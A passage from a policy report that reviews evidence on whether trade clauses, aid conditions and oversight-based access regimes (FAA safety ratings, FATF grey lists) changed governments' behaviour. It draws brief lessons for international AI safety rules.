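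South Korea fits the European pattern. In February 2021 its parliament ratified three ILO conventions, on freedom of association, collective bargaining and forced labour, after Korean unions had campaigned for three decades. Raess (2021), in *Are social clauses really just hidden protectionism?*, counts this as a great success for the EU. The EU–South Korea trade agreement had applied since 2011, and its labour chapter provides for a panel of experts but no trade penalty. So a clause without trade penalties can help change the law, at least where a strong domestic movement already wants the change.

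In *Can human rights conditionality reduce repression?*, Donno and Neureiter (2018) find that human rights clauses in the EU's agreements with developing countries were associated with more political freedom and less physical abuse by the state only where the country depended more heavily on EU aid. If the clauses only recorded good intentions, the link should have appeared regardless of how much aid a country needed. The compliance formula, p(V − A) > C, predicts this pattern, since a country that relies on the EU has more to lose. However, poor, aid-dependent countries may differ in other ways too, and the EU could have used the aid itself as leverage.

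Jung (2025) looks at the opposite situation, in which a country trades heavily with partners that reject liberal human rights norms. These ties weakened the EU's conditions and made trade negotiations more likely to fail. EU pressure during negotiations could still improve human rights, but stricter conditions did not significantly increase compliance. In the formula, a better outside option raises A, and tougher wording does not offset that if p stays the same.

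Selection probably explains a good part of Hafner-Burton's estimate. But the findings of Kim and of Donno and Neureiter are hard to explain if governments would have acted the same way without the clauses.

### More conventions, few signs of better practice

The newer studies mostly concern labour, where researchers can compare the law with what happens at work. In *Regional Trade Agreements and the Spread of International Labours Standards*, Siroën and Andrade (2016) followed 141 countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that labour provisions led to more ratifications of ILO conventions but did not significantly improve the treatment of workers.

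Bazillier and Rana (2025), in *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements*, reach a similar result by comparing how countries changed after accepting a clause with how other countries changed over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). Labour provisions as a whole had no significant effect. Legally enforceable ones led countries to ratify more ILO conventions, especially in agreements between developing countries, but did not significantly reduce reported violations of ILO standards.

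Francois and colleagues used a broader sample, with data on more than 120 countries. For agreements signed by developing countries between 1995 and 2010, they used synthetic difference-in-differences to compare countries whose agreements had a given type of provision with countries whose agreements did not. Every country in the comparison had signed some trade agreement, so the growth in trade that usually follows should not distort the result.

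Enforceable labour provisions were associated with a rise in an overall index of labour regulation of 0.9 per cent of its average in EU agreements and 0.3 per cent in others, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The only labour result close to significance was an 8.6 per cent fall in the index for employee representation under non-EU agreements. Civil rights did not change significantly either, but some of these estimates are very imprecise. Enforceable civil rights provisions in non-EU agreements were associated with a 31 per cent rise in the index for freedom of association, and even that was not significant. Only two agreements in the data, covering eight countries, contained such provisions.

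Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso ask whether more detailed clauses work better. The EU's 2003 agreement with Chile and Japan's 2007 agreement with Chile both provide for cooperation on labour. The Japanese agreement provides for little more than raising public awareness of labour law, while the EU agreement sets up committees, consultations with civil society and regular reviews. The two would be treated as the same in studies that only record whether a clause exists.

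They therefore built an index of depth from an ILO database, which lists 39 topics for obligations, 12 for cooperation and monitoring, and 24 for settling disputes. For each type of provision, a country's score is the share of the listed topics that appear in the most detailed agreement it has signed. The "hard" index averages the three shares for countries with at least one agreement that provides for settling labour disputes. The sample includes 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021. The outcomes are two scores for workers' rights, one for the law and one for practice, covering subjects such as child labour, wages and collective bargaining.

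A simple comparison over time shows no clear link between the hard index and rights in law (coefficient 0.409, standard error 0.440). To deal with selection, Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso used the share of labour provisions in the agreements that a country's trading partners have signed as an instrumental variable. The idea is that a country whose partners often sign such clauses will probably have to accept one too, whatever its own labour record. With this instrument, the coefficient on rights in law rises to 3.045, with a standard error of 1.058. An increase of one standard deviation in depth adds about 0.6 points to a score that averages 8.9. For rights in practice, the coefficient is 0.663 and not significant.

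They conclude that hard clauses improve the law but not practice. The finding about law depends heavily on the instrument, which multiplied the estimate by more than seven. Partners that sign many labour clauses may also send labour experts, fund unions or lobby for reform directly. If so, the estimated effect of the clauses would include the effects of that activity.

The finding on practice is also uncertain. Its standard error is 1.359, so the true coefficient could be zero or as large as the coefficient for the law. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso tested directly whether hard clauses widen the gap between law and practice and found that they do, but the result was significant only at the weaker 10 per cent level. It is fairer to say that they found an improvement in the law and could not detect one in practice.

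### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a hard clause. The EU's standard human rights clause lets it suspend an agreement after serious violations without using the treaty's ordinary dispute procedure. Hafner-Burton counts a clause as hard if the partner can withhold benefits, so many EU agreements qualify. Francois and colleagues call a provision enforceable only if its wording is precise and the dispute procedure covers it. None of the 16 EU agreements with civil rights provisions meets that test. The positive result for hard clauses and the later null result for enforceable ones therefore come from largely different sets of treaties.

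The studies also measure different outcomes. Francois and colleagues use a regulation index that covers working time, dismissal, strikes and types of employment contract. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso score laws against ILO standards on matters such as forced labour and child labour. If a government banned child labour to satisfy a trade partner but left its dismissal rules alone, its score would rise on the second index but not the first. Neither index covers torture, so neither can confirm or refute Hafner-Burton's findings.

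The studies disagree about the direction of selection bias. Spilker and Böhmelt think that countries with good rights records sign hard clauses, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso infer from the jump in their estimates that rich countries demand the strictest clauses from partners with weak labour rights, which would make the clauses look less effective. Both could be true, because a government considering a human rights clause may worry about its own security forces, while a rich country negotiating on labour often worries about cheap competition.

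Measures of practice also miss violations that nobody reports. A clause that brings in monitors or encourages workers to complain could therefore raise the number of recorded violations even while conditions improve. This might help explain the results of a study by Kareem, which Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso also review. It found that American and European agreements with labour provisions were associated with more violations in practice, even though the European ones were also associated with better laws.

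### Inspectors and budgets

Fewer studies have measured enforcement, the step between passing a law and improving working conditions. Dewan and Ronconi, in another study that Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso summarise, counted labour inspectors and inspections in 25 Latin American countries from 2000 to 2012. Countries that signed a trade agreement with the United States gained more of both, because their labour agencies received larger budgets. An index of laws would miss this change in government behaviour.

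Cooperation may matter as much as penalties. Bazillier and Rana find fewer labour violations where an agreement sets up a standing system of cooperation. The effect comes mainly from agreements between rich and poor countries. In *Labor Clauses in Preferential Trade Agreements*, Bellakhal, Ben Kheder and Haffoudhi studied informal work, which labour law barely reaches, in 112 countries from 2000 to 2017. Trade agreements generally increased informal work in low- and middle-income countries, with or without labour clauses. It fell only where the clauses relied on deep cooperation and the partner was a high-income country.

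Rich countries that insist on enforceable clauses do not necessarily help pay for enforcement. Francois and colleagues found that developing countries that accepted enforceable labour provisions from the EU received about $93 million less in total EU aid than similar countries, and their aid for labour projects did not increase significantly. They suggest donors may take acceptance of a binding clause as a sign that a country can manage without help. Giving less aid would be the wrong response to a government that is willing to comply but has too few inspectors.

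### One factory at a time

An ordinary labour clause holds a government responsible for conditions across its whole economy, and breaches can be very difficult to prove. In 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was breaking the labour terms of its trade agreement with the United States. This was a hard clause, and the United States tried to use it, but a panel did not rule until 2017. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour law at several workplaces but, according to a commentary in The Strategist, did not find that this had affected trade. The clause covered only failures that affected trade, so Guatemala faced no penalty.

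The United States, Mexico and Canada tried a different design in the USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism deals with one workplace at a time. If American officials believe a Mexican factory is denying its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively, they can ask Mexico to review the case, and Mexico has 45 days to do so. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final settlement of customs accounts for the factory's goods. If a panel confirms the violation, the United States can withdraw the tariff preference from those goods, and it can eventually block goods from repeat offenders.

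The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where officials of the existing union had allegedly destroyed ballots in a vote on the workers' contract. The workers voted again under observation and rejected the contract. In early 2022 they elected an independent union, which negotiated a pay rise of 8.5 per cent. By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than thirty times. In most cases the company or the Mexican government agreed to a remedy before any panel ruled.

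Cambodia's bonus went to the whole country, but under the Mexican mechanism only the firm that breaks the rules can lose its market access. The United States loses little by punishing one firm, since the rest of the trade continues, so the threat is easier to believe. Officials also don't need to show that a whole country's labour policy is failing.

Practice changed at Silao, and the large statistical studies rarely detect such changes. But unions and officials choose which factories to pursue, and nobody knows how many similar disputes would have ended well without the mechanism. The mechanism covers only the rights to organise and bargain, not wages, safety or child labour. It also builds on a labour reform that Mexico passed in 2019, before the trade agreement took effect and partly to win support for the agreement in the American Congress. An export licence for a single data centre could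 also tie a penalty directly to a violation, but it would not by itself give the host country a law or a regulator.

### Joining the European Union

Countries must meet conditions on democracy and human rights before they can join the EU. Hafner-Burton calls the membership negotiations the best example of trade agreements influencing human rights, but notes that an economic union offers far more than almost any other trade deal. Francois and colleagues similarly left accession countries out of their study because these countries received large financial transfers and cooperated with the EU much more deeply. Their finding that labour clauses have little effect therefore does not apply to accession.

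Slovakia allows a comparison of the two kinds of condition in a single country. In the 1990s it had an agreement with the EU that included a hard human rights clause, but the EU did not suspend the agreement when the Slovak government mistreated its opponents and minorities. Instead, as Hafner-Burton explains, the EU pressured Slovakia by delaying membership talks. A new government came to power after the 1998 election and made reforms, the talks opened in 2000, and Slovakia joined in 2004. Slovak voters deserve much of the credit, since the old government had not given in to the pressure. But the prospect of membership gave the new government a reason to act quickly, and the human rights clause had produced no comparable change.

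In the compliance formula, EU membership made V very large, and A was low because no other bloc offered anything similar. The European Commission also reported on each candidate every year, so candidates found it hard to hide a lack of progress. An ordinary clause usually offers a smaller benefit, which the partner already has when the dispute begins.

The promise of EU membership encourages reform only while candidates believe it. Turkey opened negotiations in 2005, but they had stalled by 2018, and a government that no longer expects to join has little reason to carry out reforms. Once a country joins, the EU can still fine it or withhold money, but it can no longer threaten to keep it out.

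## Did conditions on aid change policy or rights?

A lender that pays in instalments should not lose its leverage in this way, because it can hold back the next payment. From 1980 the World Bank, often alongside the IMF, lent large sums on this principle. Until then, most development money paid for investments such as roads and dams. The new "structural adjustment" loans supported a government's general finances in return for promises to cut budget deficits, lower trade barriers or sell state companies.

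Lenders usually paid even when borrowers broke their promises, and reform succeeded mainly where domestic politics already favoured it. Research on EU aid is more encouraging about rights and democracy, but the gains were small and temporary and may have come from the money rather than the conditions.

### Lenders that paid anyway

A typical World Bank adjustment loan carried about 45 conditions. The borrower had to meet some of them before the Bank approved the loan and others before it released each instalment. Like Cambodia's quota bonus, these loans were designed to put the condition before the benefit. But a World Bank review in 1992 found that borrowers had met only about half of the conditions and had still received nearly all of the money. Pakistan received 22 adjustment loans between 1970 and 1997, all on condition that it reduce its budget deficit, but the deficit stayed at about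 7 per cent of national income.

Lenders had several reasons to overlook a breach. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) quotes a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, who said that agencies judged their programmes by how much they paid out. Unspent money could mean a smaller budget the next year, and by the time anyone evaluated the results, most of the people responsible had moved to other jobs. Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana, also recalled pressure from businesses, which urged the release of an aid instalment because the government might not otherwise pay them on time.

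The lenders also had existing loans to protect. An earlier draft, Dollar and Svensson's *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programs?* (1998), summarises case studies by Mosley and colleagues, who argued that new money helped borrowers avoid defaulting on their debts to the World Bank, influential governments and those governments' commercial banks. A donor that wants to help poor people will also be reluctant to punish their government by withholding aid.

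All of this pushes p, the chance that a breach leads to punishment, towards zero in the compliance formula, p(V − A) > C. A bigger loan adds little incentive to comply when the borrower expects to receive it whether or not it complies.

### Which governments reformed

Dollar and Svensson started from 272 World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and had the political data they needed for 220 of them. They judged each reform's success by the verdict of the Bank's evaluation department, which reported directly to the Bank's board, not its managers. The evaluators asked whether trade had become freer or companies had actually been privatised, not only whether the government had met the loan's conditions. Their verdicts were subjective but consistent with the economic data. Three years after a programme closed, inflation had fallen by about 33 percentage points more where the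 evaluators saw success than where they saw failure.

They judged 36 per cent of the programmes to be failures. The successes and failures in the smaller sample with full data looked like this on average:

| | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
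| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

Domestic politics predicted whether a loan would succeed much better than the Bank's own actions did. In the statistical model, a recently elected government had a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. Elections, political stability, ethnic divisions and time in office were enough to predict the outcome of three-quarters of the loans correctly.

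The failed programmes received almost 50% more supervision than the successful ones. Supervision probably didn't cause the failures, since the World Bank sent more staff when a programme was going badly. To allow for this, Dollar and Svensson used instrumental variables such as a country's population and region, which affected how much staff time it received but apparently not whether its reforms succeeded. After this correction, they found no detectable effect of preparation or supervision on success.

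They conclude that lenders should look for reformers instead of trying to create them. The evidence on domestic politics is strong, but the evidence that the Bank's effort made no difference is weaker. After the correction, the margin of error for preparation was so wide that it included both zero and the benefit the uncorrected model found. The correction also did not cover the number of conditions or the size of the loan.

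The study also could not test whether conditional loans cause reform, because every programme in it included a conditional loan. A government that already wants reform may still benefit from a binding promise, which can reassure investors or make it harder for opponents to undo the reforms. Dollar and Svensson consider this the best argument for such loans. But investors learn little from a loan that the Bank would also have given to a government that did not intend to reform.

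Many such governments did apply. According to the economist Paul Collier, whose work the 1998 draft reviews, African governments almost never turned down a reform package, even if they had little intention of sustaining the reforms. A government loses nothing by signing if the lender pays whether or not the reforms happen. Spilker and Böhmelt described the opposite selection effect for trade agreements, where governments that expected to break a hard clause avoided signing it.

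*Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work* (Svensson, 2003) proposes making recipients compete for part of the aid budget. An official who released money to a country that had not reformed would be taking it from one that had, and an official who withheld it could give it to another country instead of leaving it unspent. Managers might resist competition because it would reduce their discretion, and recipients could undermine it by agreeing not to compete.

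### A natural experiment with EU aid

The World Bank's loans mostly concerned economic policy. The effect of aid on rights is harder to study, because donors may reward countries that already respect rights or give extra aid to countries that don't. Either practice would produce a misleading link between aid and rights.

Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, found a source of variation in aid that is unrelated to the recipient's conduct. EU governments take six-month turns chairing the Council of the EU, where their ministers meet. The country that chairs it from July to December oversees the Council's work on the next year's budget and can steer aid towards its former colonies. The order was fixed long in advance and was mostly alphabetical in the period they studied. When Belgium's turn came in 2001, for example, Rwanda and Burundi could expect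 more EU aid.

The study covers the budgets set under twenty presidencies, from 1986 to 2005. It first estimates how much extra aid a country received when its former coloniser held the presidency, then uses that extra aid to predict rights and democracy over the next four years. For example, a presidency in 2001 shapes the 2002 budget, and the outcomes are averages for 2003 to 2006.

Carnegie and Marinov call the extra aid considerable. Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, re-ran their analysis on the original data and estimated the increase at about 16 per cent (0.15 on a logarithmic scale), or 13 per cent after adding controls such as income and trade.

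The measure of rights is an index from 0 to 14 that covers freedom of speech, religion, movement and assembly, workers' rights and the right to choose a government. In Iannantuoni's replication, multiplying aid by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale) raised the index by 2.08 points, with a standard error of 0.88. The average increase in aid was much smaller, at 16 per cent or 0.15 log units, which corresponds to about 0.3 points (0.15 × 2.08).

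Carnegie and Marinov also found an improvement in democracy, measured on a scale from −10 to 10. The replication produced an estimate of 2.38 with a standard error of 1.62, so the effect could easily be due to chance. The two analyses calculate their margins of error differently, so the democracy result depends on a technical choice on which researchers could reasonably disagree.

Devpolicy's *Aid, democracy and rights* (2013), a commentary on an early version of the study, explains that the improvements faded once the extra aid ended, with democracy declining more slowly than human rights. The compliance formula would predict this if governments were responding to the size of the reward. The decline also means the extra aid did not create institutions strong enough to protect rights without it.

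### Who received the extra aid?

Iannantuoni mainly challenges the increase in aid itself. Six former colonial powers held the budget-setting presidency in 12 of the 20 years. Looking at each year separately, she found that former colonies received significantly more than other recipients only under the two French presidencies, in 1989 and 2000, and even those differences disappeared when she added controls. Before controls, Britain's former colonies received less than other countries in two of the three years Britain held the presidency.

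These yearly comparisons are between countries, whereas the original study compared each country with itself over time. The difference matters because a former French colony might always receive more EU aid than a former British one, whoever holds the presidency. Comparing each country with itself showed no general pattern either. Of the 109 former colonies, 49 received less aid after their former coloniser's presidency than after others. Only three received significantly more, and one significantly less. With 109 tests, chance would produce about five significant results. But most of these countries had only one to three relevant presidencies, so a real increase would have been very hard to detect in any one of them.

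The average increase therefore seems real, but nobody can say with confidence which countries it describes. Iannantuoni points out that this limits how far the result applies elsewhere but doesn't make it invalid. If the finding came mainly from a few former French or Belgian colonies, it would be a poor guide to aid for Indonesia or Kenya.

Governments also favour countries that were never their colonies, so she then measured influence by each recipient's share of the presiding country's own aid. Recipients with a larger share also tended to get more aid from the EU. With this measure, she again found better scores on the 14-point rights index, though the estimate was only about half as large. She found no significant effect on democracy. Neither method showed an effect on a second human rights measure, which was designed to adjust for monitors becoming stricter over time.

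Iannantuoni labels the paper preliminary. The order of the presidencies is close to random, but the broader measure has a weakness because a government may increase aid to a country in response to improvements already under way. Even so, a result that appears on one rights index and not on another is weak support for a large aid programme.

### The effect of money and the effect of a condition

The amount of aid changed with the presidency, but the EU's conditions stayed the same. The study therefore measures the effect of raising V, the value of the benefit, and cannot show what would have happened if the EU had given the same money unconditionally. Carnegie and Marinov argue that the conditions were responsible, citing the timing of events and evidence from individual countries. They may be right, but EU money could also have paid for election officials or legal aid, whose benefits would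 also have faded with the funding.

Evidence on corruption gives their explanation some support. Ishikawa's master's thesis, *Reducing or Fueling* (2020), used the same rotating presidency and found that extra EU aid reduced most types of corruption very slightly. Ishikawa attributes this to the EU having little interest in imposing sanctions over corruption, whereas it sometimes imposed them over human rights and democracy. If so, the same money achieved more where a breach was more likely to have consequences. But corruption may simply be harder to reduce.

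*Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Rights?* (Ahmed 2016) found that American aid reduced political rights in a sample of about 150 countries. The paper used political divisions in the House of Representatives as a source of variation in aid, since these divisions affect American aid budgets but have little to do with conditions in a recipient country. Aid can have this effect because a government that can pay its soldiers and supporters with foreign money needs taxpayers' consent less. Together with the EU results, this finding suggests that the effect of aid depends a good deal on what the donor demands and enforces.

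When the economist Chris Blattman posted an early version of the Carnegie and Marinov study on his blog, readers suggested another possible explanation. Officials in Brussels might pay more attention to a country while its former coloniser holds the EU presidency, and that attention alone might lead the country's government to behave better. One of the researchers replied that another country has taken over the presidency by the time the EU allocates the money. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because contacts and scrutiny can outlast a six-month term.

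Policy advice tends not to separate the effects of money, conditions and monitoring. The policy brief *Democracy Aid* (Kelemen and Knutsen 2026) recommends linking aid for democracy to political conditions and monitoring, partly because a study of 126 recipient countries found that EU democracy projects helped. The EU combines those projects with both conditions and monitoring, so their success does not show how much either contributed. The brief also cites research finding that closer monitoring of technical assistance made it harder for African leaders to hand it out as patronage, and that they then made more concessions to their opponents. In that case, monitoring may have mattered more than any threat to cut the aid.

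### A reward for passing a published test

The United States tried to avoid the problems of reform loans by paying for results already achieved. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that Congress created in 2004, offered large grants to poor countries that scored well on a published list of indicators, such as corruption, civil liberties, health spending and trade policy. Outside bodies supplied the scores. In general, a country had to beat the median for its income group on corruption and on at least half of all the indicators.

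This design should make the threat more credible, because an official who wants to pay a failing country has to justify overriding a published score. Like Svensson's proposal, it also makes countries compete with each other, because a country measured against the median can improve and still fail if its competitors improve faster.

Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2010), in *Does conditionality work?*, tested whether the prospect of these grants led governments to control corruption better. They compared how corruption control changed in countries that had a reason to respond and in other countries, defining the first group in several ways. They found a strong response soon after the announcement, before the agency had paid out much money. The response then weakened as governments became less certain about when the grants would arrive and how large they would be.

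That pattern fits the expanded formula, whose left side is (p + q − 1)(V − A), where q is the chance that a complying government gets the benefit. Publishing the test made the requirement clear, but passing it did not guarantee a grant, because the agency's board still chose among the countries that passed. The outcome also calls for caution because corruption scores rely heavily on the opinions of experts and businesspeople, who may credit a government for announcing a campaign before bribery has fallen. For AI safety rules, a published test would need indicators that outsiders could check and a firm date for the reward.

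### Lenders with other terms

A government can also escape a condition by borrowing elsewhere. During the Cold War, many could threaten to turn to the Soviet Union, and Hernandez and Scott's *Costly Signals?* cites research showing that recipients often ignored Western conditions. Donors generally withdrew aid as threatened only when they had little strategic reason to give it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the value of the outside option (A) fell for many countries, and Western conditions became more believable.

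Chinese finance has since given many of them an alternative again. Diego Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received Chinese aid. So a rival can weaken conditions even for governments that stay with the original lender, because the lender softens its terms to keep them. China chooses where to give aid, so it is hard to be sure how much of the difference its aid caused.

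Having fewer conditions does not necessarily mean less reform. In Dollar and Svensson's data, successful and failed programmes had almost the same number of conditions. If the World Bank dropped only demands it had never enforced, it gave up very little.

Chinese loans also come with terms. In 2011 Ghana agreed to borrow $3 billion from the China Development Bank, mostly for infrastructure connected with its new oil industry. Opposition members of parliament objected to using the country's oil as security and worried about the effect on relations with the World Bank and the IMF. A loan like this may set no conditions on elections or budgets, but its repayment terms still make it worth less to the borrower than the headline sum. Despite the loan agreement, Ghana went to the IMF for help in 2015.

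### When the donor stops paying

Lenders that rarely cut off aid could do so more often, but a cut can hurt the people whom the condition was meant to protect. Hernandez and Scott studied American democracy aid to developing countries from 1982 to 2013. They focused on the roughly one-third that went to civil society groups, such as organisations that monitor the government. They counted a cut as a "shock" if it was among the largest 15 per cent of reductions relative to the size of the recipient's economy. They left out established democracies, which often lose this aid because they no longer need it.

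In the year after a shock, a country's human rights scores were about 2.5 to 2.8 per cent worse, which is roughly a tenth of a point on one measure, a five-point scale of political terror. The estimate was statistically significant in six of the eight main versions of the model. Cuts to other kinds of democracy aid, such as support for courts and ministries, had no significant effect.

Aid cuts and repression could be linked because the United States cuts aid when a government becomes more repressive. Hernandez and Scott found that this does happen, but they also used a model that estimates influence in both directions and concluded that repression increases after the cuts. That conclusion depends on assumptions about which factors affect only aid or only repression. The relationship is also an average, and it is difficult to point to individual cases of a small change in a score. Their example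 is Guatemala, where the United States sharply reduced aid to civil society in 2006, and violence and repression then increased.

They suggest two reasons. The groups that defend people's rights become weaker, and the government concludes that the donor no longer cares. Both reduce p in the formula, because a donor is less likely to learn of a breach without local monitors and less likely to act on one if it has lost interest. Withdrawing this kind of aid punishes the wrong people, since the government never received the money. An independent AI regulator that relied on a foreign donor for its staff would be vulnerable to the same mistake.

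Aid that goes directly to a government carries a different risk. Earlier research that Hernandez and Scott build on found that sudden large cuts in overall aid made armed conflict more likely, because a government with less money has less to offer potential rebels. Cambodia's yearly bonus avoided most of this risk, because a smaller bonus took away nothing the factories already had.

### Less aid to bargain with

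Since 2025 donors have had much less aid to offer or withdraw. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent after inflation in 2025, to $174.3 billion. This was the largest yearly fall on record and followed a 6.1 per cent fall in 2024. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three-quarters of the total decline. Direct aid from these countries to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 per cent. The OECD projected a further fall of 5.8 per cent for 2026, which would leave total aid about 28 per cent below its 2024 level.

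A smaller aid budget lowers V, but the effect on leverage depends on what happens to A. In the earlier example, V = 100 and A = 60. If the donor cuts its offer by 23 per cent and the recipient's other source of money is unaffected, V − A falls from 40 to 17, so the donor loses more than half of its leverage.

The result is different if the alternative was American aid. Britain reduced its aid by 10.8 per cent in 2025. Suppose it offered a country 100 before the cuts, and the country could otherwise have got 60 from the United States. After both cuts, the British offer (V) is about 89 and the American alternative (A) is about 26, so V − A rises from 40 to 63. Donors that have cut less may therefore have gained influence over countries that used to rely on the United States, unless China or the Gulf states replace the lost American aid. The United Arab Emirates increased its aid by 55.5 per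 cent in 2025, although much of the increase was humanitarian aid for the West Bank and Gaza.

The cuts have probably done more damage to q, since they were mostly unrelated to how well recipients had kept their side of a bargain. In 2023 the United States spent $370.8 million on democracy, human rights and governance in the Western Balkans and the EU's eastern neighbours, and the policy site BST Europe reports that the vast majority of that funding has ended. Governments that saw this happen have good reason to doubt the next promise. If p is 0.5, the left side of the formula reaches zero once q falls to 0.5, however much money is on offer.

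Multilateral lenders are in a better position. Donors' core contributions to the World Bank rose 6.4 per cent in 2025, and those to regional development banks rose 11.9 per cent. These lenders can still offer a government enough money to influence its decisions, as long as they are more willing to withhold it than the World Bank was in the 1980s.

The EU has been reluctant to use its remaining leverage to promote democracy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the EU's use of democracy-related conditions and sanctions in 2024 as sparing and, if anything, increasingly cautious. The EU is increasingly interested in other kinds of conditions. In May 2026 its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, signalled that countries with close ties to Russia or Iran could lose support (Brussels Signal, *EU aid set to become a lever against partners of Russia and Iran*, 2026).

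## What happened when access depended on a country's oversight system?

Conditions on trade and aid mostly required governments to restrain themselves, for instance by not jailing opponents or by letting workers form unions. AI safety rules would mostly require a government to supervise companies. That takes inspectors, technical knowledge and legal powers, and a government that wants to comply may lack all three. Four older regimes, covering airlines, banks, nuclear material and personal data, have made access depend on this kind of supervision.

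In all four cases, some governments that wanted access changed their laws, built up their regulators or let inspectors in. It is harder to tell whether the new systems prevented much harm. In banking, which has the most detailed records, most countries now have satisfactory laws, but few supervise banks effectively.

### Aviation: grading the regulator

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, then began developing a programme to check whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly, according to an FAA order. The programme gives each country a grade that applies to every airline based there.

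The standard comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight elements that a country needs. Two are legislation and regulations, and the others include qualified staff, licensing, continuing surveillance of airlines and a way to resolve the problems it reveals. A country with the required laws can therefore still fail because of a shortage of trained inspectors or poor record-keeping alone.

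Airlines from a country that fails the FAA's oversight review may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, as the FAA explained when it downgraded Costa Rica. This compromise dates from the start of the program. By late 1992 American officials had visited 15 countries and found that nine lacked adequate oversight. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, records that the government turned down new airlines from those nine but let existing ones keep flying. The FAA thought the existing airlines had established safety records, and it worried that foreign governments would retaliate. A freeze is easier to impose than a ban, which makes punishment more likely, but it has little effect if a country's airlines have no plans to expand.

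The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand's aviation safety rating in 2015 over a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). But ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* reports that Thai Airways had already dropped its loss-making American flights and had no immediate plans to resume them, even after the upgrade.

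Thailand took nearly ten years to regain its top safety rating from the FAA. *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), a statement from the Thai regulator, CAAT, reports that a reassessment that began in November 2024 found 36 shortcomings, and that the FAA restored the rating in April 2025. In The Nation's *Thailand eyes FAA top safety rating after nearly 10 years*, the regulator's director said one reason to persist was that other countries, including South Korea, also rely on the American rating. This gave the United States more leverage over Thailand than it would have had from its own air routes alone. The director also described a resolution to protect the regulator from political interference, which parliament might later turn into law.

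The FAA downgraded Malaysia's air safety rating in 2019. Malaysia was passing again by April 2025, when an FAA list still showed Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states as failing. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* uses a model of the whole economy to trace how the damage spread from airlines to other industries. Such losses help explain why governments respond, but they are not evidence that flying became safer.

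The safety evidence comes mainly from ICAO's own audits of its members. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that 68 per cent of audited states had no formal programme for monitoring whether airlines followed the rules, and cited ICAO's finding that regions with weaker oversight had higher accident rates. This is a correlation, and poorer regions may also have older aircraft and worse airports, but it does link supervision to actual harm, which most research on labour clauses does not. Many states still fall well short of the standard. In ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024*, the average state had implemented 68.67 per cent of the audited requirements, and only 56.05 per cent of those on accident investigation.

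The EU runs a parallel system that can also ban individual airlines. *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* (Wood, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the EU had bans on 154 airlines and had found the authorities of 16 countries deficient. A country that fails both assessments has fewer profitable routes left.

### Money laundering: a list that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations for stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. It has 39 members, but about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the recommendations. Assessors, many of them officials from other governments, grade each country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work.

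A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it moves too slowly, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. In October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from this list. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that the FATF had put Vietnam on notice for slow reform. A second list, the "blacklist", contains only Iran, North Korea and Burma.

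Grey-listing carries no formal sanction. The penalty depends on banks, whose own regulators require them to look harder at risky customers and fine them if they don't. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion for failures over money laundering and sanctions. The FATF's list gives banks a simple way to decide which customers are risky, and regulators encourage them to use it. In a notice carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime office tells American institutions to take the lists into account.

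Morse (2019) argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that this process had spread laws against terrorist financing around the world. In a later talk about her book on the subject, she said that in 2009, before the current lists began, about 20 per cent of the countries that were never listed had a strong law against terrorist financing, while none of the countries that would later be listed did. Once the lists were running, almost every listed country had a strong law within 60 months, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer than many countries that were. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking acted fastest.

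Selection is less of a worry here than it was for trade clauses, because countries did not volunteer for the list. The FATF picked those with the weakest systems, which should have made the list look ineffective. But the near-100 per cent figure measures the effect of listing as a whole, so it cannot show how much the banks contributed. A listed country also gets specific tasks, regular reviews and diplomatic pressure, and it stays on the list until it has done what the FATF asked.

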